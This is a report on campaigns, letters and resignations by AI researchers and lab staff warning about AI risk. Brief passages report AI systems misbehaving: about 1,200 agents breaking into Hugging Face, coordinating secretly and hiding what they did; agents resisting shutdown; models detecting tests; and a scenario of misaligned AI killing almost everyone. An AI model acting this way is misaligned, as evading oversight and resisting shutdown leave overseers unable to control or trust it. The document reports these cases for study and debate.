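The organisers offer examples but do not ask signatories to endorse any of them. One would bar AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a limit the US and China have already accepted in principle. Another, taken from the Beijing statement, would forbid systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. A third would forbid any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. Other examples cover mass surveillance, bots that pretend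 to be human, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, all of which also worry people who do not fear superintelligence.

The campaign invites only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign. Its staff review each submission and send a confirmation email. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, and the campaign has since counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Kate Crawford, known for her work on the labour and environmental costs of AI. Senior lab staff also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The campaign's list of prominent signatories does not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei.

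Opponents of regulation say it blocks innovation. Russell told reporters it was nonsense that people had to choose between useful AI and safety from uncontrollable AI. Another objection is that the labs already set their own limits. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, requires it to halt development if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability before adequate safeguards are in place. The organisers count such rules as early red lines but consider them insufficient. Each company defines the danger in its own way, and nobody outside the company can enforce the rule.

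The organisers point to earlier treaties, including several from the Cold War, as evidence that a binding agreement is possible. Their best example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 is a weaker precedent because it created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. AI may be harder to inspect than nerve gas because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them.

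On 10 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, governments still had no agreement of the kind the campaign wanted. Two recent texts come closest. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched one of them on 21 September, a call that 22 political leaders had endorsed, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The call does not define the thresholds and is not binding, and neither the US nor China was on the list of endorsers.

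Countries and companies reached the second agreement in November, with French President Emmanuel Macron as host. Under the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the companies promised outside testing and ways to shut their systems down, but that the text sets no shared risk limits. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, which had helped launch the red lines campaign, said the agreement was too weak.

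The shutdown promise resembles one of the campaign's examples, but it is not a red line, because a red line would bar a company from building a system it could not shut down, and someone outside the company would check. As a less ambitious fallback for the end of 2026, the organisers suggested either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to begin negotiating a treaty. Governments could still take either step before the deadline, though neither would produce enforceable limits by then.

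The organisers also report that the same six areas of concern, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, came up at each of six workshops in five countries. This is modest evidence of agreement, because the organisers convened the workshops and people can share concerns without agreeing on where to set limits.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

FLI released another, more demanding statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments could lift it only if there were "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause letter, the statement has no time limit, and it does not restrict models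 weaker than superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives no test for either of the conditions in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, scientific consensus and public buy-in. The organisers of the Asilomar principles required the support of 90% of participants, but FLI does not say what share of scientists would make a consensus, or which scientists would count. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a favourable opinion poll. It is also unclear which systems the prohibition would cover. FLI's note introducing the statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet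 the second definition well before the first, so a regulator would have to choose between them.

This looseness allowed people with different aims to sign. Bengio said in the release that scientists must find out how to build systems that cannot harm people in order to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry said there was no need to pursue superintelligence. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts wanted to ban it, but Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. His reading fits the first condition but fits the second less well, because even a provably safe superintelligence would have to wait until the public wanted it.

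FLI looked for signatories well outside computer science. Hinton and Wozniak signed alongside the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Members of the public could sign too. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures in its newsletter in late 2025. FLI's statement page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another FLI page showed 134,015 in August. Either the total nearly doubled in a month or the pages use different counting methods. These numbers measure the reach of a public petition and are weak evidence of expert opinion.

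FLI released a US poll with the statement. In the poll, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark counted everyone outside that 5% as opposed, saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who did not choose the status quo may be undecided or want only light regulation. The 64% is a better measure of support for the statement, though it covers only one of the statement's two conditions.

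Figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have called FLI's work doomerism that would slow innovation and give ground to China. FLI's supporters reply that countries can get most of the benefits from controllable AI tools for medicine, energy and education, without superintelligence. This reply addresses the worry about lost benefits better than the one about China. A government that sees superintelligence as a decisive military advantage will not settle for better medical tools if it expects its rival to keep developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have to bind both the United States and China, and the statement contains no plan for that.

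### Joint papers as statements

Researchers also make joint appeals by writing papers together. People who sign an open letter usually receive a finished text and accept or refuse it, whereas a journal normally requires every author to approve the final version. Authors also have to explain their reasoning, so critics can dispute a particular step instead of guessing what a signatory meant. Because few people can share this work, papers have dozens of authors, while open letters can have thousands of signatories.

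The best-known example is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 others published in *Science* in May 2024. Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang were among them, so all four conveners of the International Dialogues were working together again. Krueger, who had suggested the one-sentence statement, was also an author. The group warned of large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

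Their demands were far more detailed than the extinction statement. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For example, a lab that spends $900 million a year on making models more capable and $100 million on safety would have to raise safety spending to $450 million. If its total budget stayed the same, it would have to move about $233 million from capabilities to safety. The one-third share expresses a judgement about priorities, since nobody knows how much safety research would be enough.

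The paper also proposed that governments decide in advance what would happen if a model showed a dangerous ability. For example, if a test found that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, its developer would have to meet stricter security standards before continuing. Developers would have to show that their plans kept the risk acceptably low, instead of regulators having to prove that a model was dangerous. This approach avoids the pause letter's difficulty with a fixed date, because the restrictions tighten as a model's abilities grow. It depends heavily on the tests, though, and could fail if a model can hide its abilities.

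On 28 September 2026, another group of 22 researchers published a joint paper on an intelligence explosion, a form of recursive self-improvement in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster. The argument depends on how much the building time shrinks with each generation. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build its successor. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. If each takes 90% as long, the limit is ten years. If the times do not shrink, there is no explosion.

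Real progress would meet physical limits long before the series ended. Even if AI systems wrote code and planned experiments much faster than people, they would still have to wait for chips, electricity and the results of long training runs. Researchers who expect an explosion think better methods will avoid much of this delay, while sceptics such as STABL doubt that AI research will speed up so easily. The disagreement matters for every statement that relies on governments. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate could arrive in time on the ten-year path, but would come three years too late on the two-year path.

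## How former lab staff come to speak together

Frontier-lab employees see models before release and hear what managers say in private, so they can warn about things that academics and campaigners never see. They also risk more by speaking, because confidentiality agreements limit what they can reveal and company shares may make up most of their wealth. Many of those who now speak publicly first objected inside the company, then resigned, and later found others who had left for similar reasons.

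### Objecting from inside

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, spent about six months trying to change Google's conduct before he announced his resignation in July 2026. His complaint was about military and police use of AI, not existential risk, but he has described each step in unusual detail. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he began in January, after Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people. He objected to Google selling cloud services to parts of that department. His campaign grew when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to supply AI without restrictions, because he expected Google to come under the same pressure.

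More than 250 employees signed a petition that Turner organised, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). He also wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that senior managers insisted Google would not sign a deal, and that they did not address his proposal before Google signed one.

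Turner criticised the contract on X while he still worked at Google. Fortune (2026) quoted his post in May, in which he said Google had accepted that it could not veto how the government used its AI. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, so Google's managers knew they risked similar treatment if they refused.

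Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these commitments are not binding. Both can be right, since a company can oppose a use of its product even after signing away the power to prevent it.

People outside a company can easily misread why someone left. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, left a few weeks after Turner published *Why I left Google DeepMind*. In a note added to the essay, Turner welcomed this as honouring a pledge Dean had made in 2018, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon contract.

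Staff who object internally can also be fired. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, shared a memo with board members in 2023 arguing that the company's security was too weak. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denies firing him for raising concerns and accused him of sharing confidential information outside the company. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the evidence is private.

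### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Until May 2024, people who resigned from OpenAI faced a further obstacle because they could lose pay they had already earned. The company paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. These units vested gradually, meaning that they became the employee's own over time. People who leave a company normally keep what has vested and lose the rest, but OpenAI's exit documents put the vested units at risk too.

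The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox that month. They worked as follows:

1. A departing employee received a letter saying that they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested units.
2. The release included a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a former employee to criticise the company. It had no end date.
3. It also forbade the person to reveal that the agreement existed.
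4. If the person refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, they could lose all their vested units.

Piper found that OpenAI had sometimes given people only seven days to decide. Its documents also let it exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which they could cash in their units. Because the company was not publicly traded, someone excluded from those sales might own units worth millions on paper but have no practical way to sell them.

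The secrecy clause made it harder for former staff to organise. Suppose ten people leave over safety and all sign the agreement. None can criticise the company in public or explain why they are silent. An outsider sees ten ordinary career moves, and each of the ten may not realise that the others also objected. The Center for AI Safety had wanted its public list of names to solve the same problem.

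Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He estimated that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, at least 85% of his family's wealth. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Because he had not signed, he could say openly that he had given up the money to keep his freedom to criticise the company.

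OpenAI changed course within days of the first Vox report. On 18 May Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision, and called this "one of the few times I've been genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He had therefore formally approved the powers he said he did not know about, though he may not have read the clauses.

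The following week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company also released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, except where it had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, which counts in its favour, but the threat could still keep people quiet because someone deciding whether to sign could not know that the company would never enforce it. If a person with $1.7 million at stake thought there was a 20% chance of losing it, refusing to sign had an expected cost of $340,000.

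In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. He said the company had begun removing these terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He conceded that some earlier agreements had not made clear whether people could disclose them.

### A Right to Warn

The exit agreements gave former staff with separate grievances a common one. On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from the agreements' non-disparagement terms, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind.

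Seven of the letter's 13 signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic, was the only current lab employee to sign by name. Of the six anonymous signatories, four still worked at OpenAI and two had left. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but were not among the 13.

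The signatories believed that AI could bring great benefits, but warned of risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. They argued that companies hold information about these risks that they have little obligation to share with governments and none to share with the public. Employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and training a dangerous model may not be illegal.

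They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or retaliate by withholding vested financial benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets.
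- It will not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the official channels had failed and then publish secrets. The signatories tried to limit this by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. But they let the employee judge whether the process was adequate. A company might fear that this would lead to leaks of security details that would help a rival or a criminal. If the company judged instead, an employee might fear that it would call any process adequate if it kept problems private.

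OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and said it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety and security committee. This addressed only part of the second principle, because a company-run hotline does not by itself reach regulators or an independent organisation. OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle in May, but it did not adopt the fourth.

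In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up federal rewards for reporting wrongdoing and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to the authorities. OpenAI said its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and in October it published its rules for raising concerns.

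### The brief on OpenAI's restructuring

Some of the same people later organised around a different promise. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and left the non-profit in control when it created a business arm in 2019. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit would have owned shares in the new company but lost control of the business. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI over its move away from its founding purpose.

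On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the federal court in California to consider an amicus brief in that case. Such a brief lets people who are not parties to a lawsuit offer the judge information or arguments. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig represented them. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright had also signed the Right to Warn letter. The new signatories included Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo and Girish Sastry.

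The former employees argued that OpenAI would violate its mission if it removed the non-profit's control. According to their brief, managers had used the structure to recruit people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere, and Altman had told staff at a 2020 meeting that the non-profit's oversight was paramount in putting safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit. These claims suited the former employees better than a general warning about extinction, because they could testify about what the company had promised them.

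OpenAI replied that its non-profit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. This did not address the main objection, because a non-profit can survive as a wealthy shareholder without the power to overrule the business. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the restructuring. Other former staff, academics and non-profits had also written to the attorneys general. The brief was one of several sources of pressure, and probably a weaker one than the two officials. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, which left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's board.

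### What the law now protects

Company promises can change, and the law has caught up with part of what the 13 signatories asked for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting either of two things to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act:

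- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk;
- a violation of the Act itself.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of these. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example by evading its developer's control. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports, and the largest must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

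These rules cover much of the first two Right to Warn principles but not the other two, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers rather than public posts. Suppose a safety tester finds that a model can disable its own monitoring. SB 53 bars her employer from firing her for taking the evidence to the attorney general, but not for publishing it on X. A colleague who trains models without responsibility for safety risks may not be covered even if he goes to the attorney general, though older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government.

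Federal protection is patchier. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would forbid retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It would stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. Without such a law, AI workers depend on federal statutes written for particular wrongs, such as securities fraud. Those statutes matter more as the labs sell shares to the public, because a lab that hides a serious safety problem may also be misleading its investors.

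A federal law could also override state protections. Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI safety bill among congressional offices in 2026, and critics objected that it would displace too much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left states free to legislate on whistleblowers. Mowshowitz reproduces Cimino's defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but rejects the draft overall because he thinks its federal standard was too weak to justify overriding any state rules.

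Employees also need to know which rules apply to them before they risk their jobs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, founded by Karl Koch, helps lab insiders who are considering speaking out. Its staff consulted more than 100 governance researchers and surveyed frontier-lab employees about the barriers they face, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. One of its services lets insiders ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information, such as whether a worrying test result is actually alarming.

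### The resignations of 2026

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent public resignations from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. The people leaving had different reasons. The most widely shared farewell came from Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic.

Sharma, in *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026), told his colleagues that "the world is in peril". He said in the next sentence, which is quoted less often, that the danger came from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or biological weapons. He praised Anthropic's intentions and listed work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. But he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

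He did not say what those pressures had led anyone to do. According to a footnote, he had set out his concerns in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. The end of non-disparagement clauses had left him free to criticise Anthropic but not to publish his evidence. Readers learned that a senior safety researcher was troubled, but could not judge whether he had good reason. He announced a period of silence and said he hoped to study poetry, so his departure did not lead directly to a campaign.

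Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September was much more confrontational. He had spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. By 10 September his post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

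*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were trying to build advanced AI first because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

Two current colleagues publicly supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, estimated the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the same post, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His figure is a personal judgement and covers a longer period than Coxon's warning about the end of the decade.

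Critics say such warnings advertise how powerful a company's products are. Coxon's finances count against that explanation. Anthropic's staff must work there for six months before their shares vest, and he left after four, as he explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked equity he had already earned, Coxon gave up shares that were two months from vesting. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but harsh criticism of that company would be unlikely to raise its value. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

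Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually make companies do so. He also reported from his own work that models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. But his larger claim was a forecast, and he admitted in TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) that the precise scenario "sounds a little bit like science fiction".

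Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit and buys Anthropic's models, doubts that there will be a sudden intelligence explosion and expects bottlenecks that take years to solve. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* sets out his view and argues that cyberattacks and threats to privacy deserve attention before extinction, whose probability is uncertain. The columnist also criticises Anthropic, asking why an intelligence explosion that started there would make anyone safer.

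### How the companies answer

In June, before Coxon resigned, Anthropic wrote that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that if the least cautious developers caught up as a result, "it could leave everyone less safe". This was its main reason for continuing, and it is close to Holden Karnofsky's argument that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. Executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI have also said that safety and capability need not conflict, because stronger models usually follow their users' intentions better, though they acknowledge that the consequences can be worse when a stronger model goes wrong.

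Dario Amodei gave a more personal defence in October, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode. Calvin had asked what Anthropic really was, given its huge computing deals and its use of Claude to develop new models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists the decisions Amodei cited, which include supporting SB 53, delaying the release of its Mythos model, refusing the Pentagon's terms and declining to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices. But most of them concern who may use a model and how, whereas Coxon objected to building more powerful models at all.

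Shaya Zarkesh, who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, argued in an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December that the company trusted its competitors too little. Anthropic keeps advancing the frontier because it does not believe anyone else should lead, and he feared that this gave it an institutional reason to assume the worst about OpenAI. He wanted Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

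Amodei has long defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading developer's safety methods spread to the rest of the industry. Zarkesh thought this had failed because Anthropic had alienated the people it hoped to influence. He complained that an essay by Amodei covered an important OpenAI safety disclosure in a single sentence. Zarkesh also praised Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it had made for safety, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage.

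In the example of two labs that both fear racing, each slows only if it thinks the other probably will. Coxon criticises Anthropic for racing, while Zarkesh criticises it for underestimating the chance that OpenAI would stop. If Zarkesh is right, better communication could lead both labs to slow, which neither can bring about alone. But the evidence in his letter is mostly his own change of mind, and trust between two chief executives would not restrain a third company. On 2 December, Amodei announced several measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next model. He gave safety as the reason, and the timing alone does not show that the letter influenced him.

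Leaving can also change what people believe, as it did for Zarkesh. He recalled calling Anthropic's culture a hive mind while he worked there. After he left, he talked to hundreds of AI workers and journalists, became more confident in his decision, and came to think he had been prejudiced against Altman. He urged his former colleagues to meet more people outside the company.

Turner's views have also widened beyond the Pentagon contract. Later in 2026, he told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own. He did not expect that to be enough, because another company would soon catch up, and he wanted the US to coordinate its own labs first and then reach an agreement with China. Although he had resigned over a single grievance, he was now advocating many of the same measures as people who had left over the risk of extinction.

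### What leavers build

Former staff have often responded to a lab they distrusted by founding another one. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and started Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to dismiss Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only stated product is a safe superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work with Sutskever, resigned the same week, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. People who leave one lab for another in this way may improve safety there, but they also add capable competitors, which makes a joint pause harder to arrange.

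Other former lab staff have built organisations that do not train frontier models. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do and whether they could escape control. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated secretly and that many had tried to hide what they had done. An outside group could publish those findings more independently than a safety team inside OpenAI, although it still relied on the company for access to the records.

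Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how advanced AI might develop. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario he published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. The writers express this speed-up as a multiplier, where ten means that the company makes ten months of progress in one.

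The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, hands more and more decisions to misaligned systems, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, rebuilds its models so that people can monitor their reasoning, and keeps control, though a small committee ends up with enormous power. The writers did not present 2027 as a certainty, and Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. Giving dates makes it easier to show publicly that the writers were wrong than if they had only said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a "global priority". The scenario is weaker evidence about the endings, because each depends on many uncertain steps.

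Geoffrey Irving's non-profit Resolution works on the narrower problem of testing the labs' alignment methods. If its researchers showed that a method failed, labs and governments would have a technical reason to stop using it. Staff who resign can write in a letter that alignment is unsolved, but the letter can't do much to solve it.

Irving also appears in frominside.ai, a collection of video testimonies from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The non-profit Palisade Research recorded the videos and shared them first with Reuters in autumn 2026. In *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade describes its aim as reducing "civilization-scale risks" from AI agents. In its own experiments, some agents resisted shutdown despite instructions to allow it.

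The organisers wanted to reach the public directly instead of warning people who already follow AI on social media. In *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent*, the French version of a Reuters report, Seetharaman reports that participants insisted their fear of extinction was sincere and not a marketing strategy. They also said that labs value employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, compared the race between frontier labs to running blindfolded and said nobody knew whether it would end with a cure for cancer, mass unemployment or everyone's death.

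Neel Nanda took part in Palisade's videos while working at Google DeepMind, where he also worked when he signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Several researchers in the videos, including some who have not resigned, explain the same fear, but Palisade chose to record people who were worried, so the videos cannot show how common this view is among lab staff.

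## How staff still inside the labs organise

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a safety bill that several of those companies opposed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

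The signatories wrote in a personal capacity. They warned that the strongest models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and said companies could feasibly test for these dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all argued against the bill, so staff who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. Signatories from Anthropic took less of a risk, because their company had secured changes to the bill and then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

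Newsom vetoed the bill before the end of the month, even though lab staff had publicly supported it against their employers' position. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that now protects some lab whistleblowers.

### What staff can use

Frontier-lab staff are hard to replace. Fortune (2024) reported that experienced researchers and engineers earned as much as $10 million, and they can usually find work at a rival. Losing safety staff can therefore weaken a lab and strengthen a rival, as happened when Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic.

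A threat to resign works best when many people make it together. Suppose a lab could lose 30 researchers without delaying its next model. If 20 threaten to resign, managers can let them go, but if 200 do, managers have to negotiate. However, the first few to resign will have lost their jobs for nothing if the rest stay.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reversed its decision, according to the forum discussion *~700 out of ~770 OpenAI employees have signed the letter*. Altman returned within days. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they could leave without losing their income. They also had a financial interest in the board reversing its decision, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale in which staff could cash in some of their shares, and the company's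 collapse would have ended it. Staff who want AI development to slow down usually have to argue against their own financial interests.

A commenter in the same discussion noticed that researchers who had co-written a paper on interpreting language models were less eager to sign. Only five of the nine who still worked at OpenAI had done so. Nine people are too few to show that safety researchers in general held back.

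Staff can also work through internal channels. They write memos, question executives at company meetings, circulate petitions and appeal directly to senior managers, as Alex Turner did at Google DeepMind. These channels let them discuss confidential information freely, but managers decide whether to respond, and outsiders rarely learn what the managers decided.

Staff who go public gain a different kind of influence, because lawmakers who would ignore a campaigner may listen to someone who trains the models. An opinion article in IPS Journal argues that engineers understand these systems better than the regulators trying to govern them or the executives deploying them.

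In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects lab employees to lose leverage over time and urges them to organise now. One likely reason is recursive self-improvement. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. If models also take over more of the research, labs will need fewer researchers, and managers will worry less about researchers' threats to leave.

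### What holds them back

Current staff face the same confidentiality agreements and risk of retaliation that *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* criticises. They have more to fear than former staff because they still depend on the company for their pay and, in some cases, a US work visa.

Unvested shares make resignation expensive. An engineer who receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $3 million if she leaves after one year, or $9 million if the company's value has tripled by then. Signing a letter costs her nothing unless the company fires her for it, which helps explain why far more employees sign letters than resign.

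US labour law does little to help staff organise. According to an article in IPS Journal, an employer can use legal challenges to delay recognising a union for months or years, and the penalties for illegally firing organisers are weak. Only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union. Employers also have no legal duty to bargain with anyone other than their own employees, so a union at Anthropic could negotiate with Anthropic but could not make OpenAI join talks about slowing the race between the two companies.

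People have also kept quiet out of embarrassment. Connor Leahy, now US director of the campaign group ControlAI, told the New York Times that people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme".

Some staff also believe that leaving would make matters worse. An engineer can apply Holden Karnofsky's argument about Anthropic to her own job and reason that if she resigns, the company may hire someone who cares less about safety. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that lab staff are difficult to replace, because an engineer who is difficult to replace could slow the lab down by leaving. If the company can easily replace her, resigning achieves little, but so does threatening to resign.

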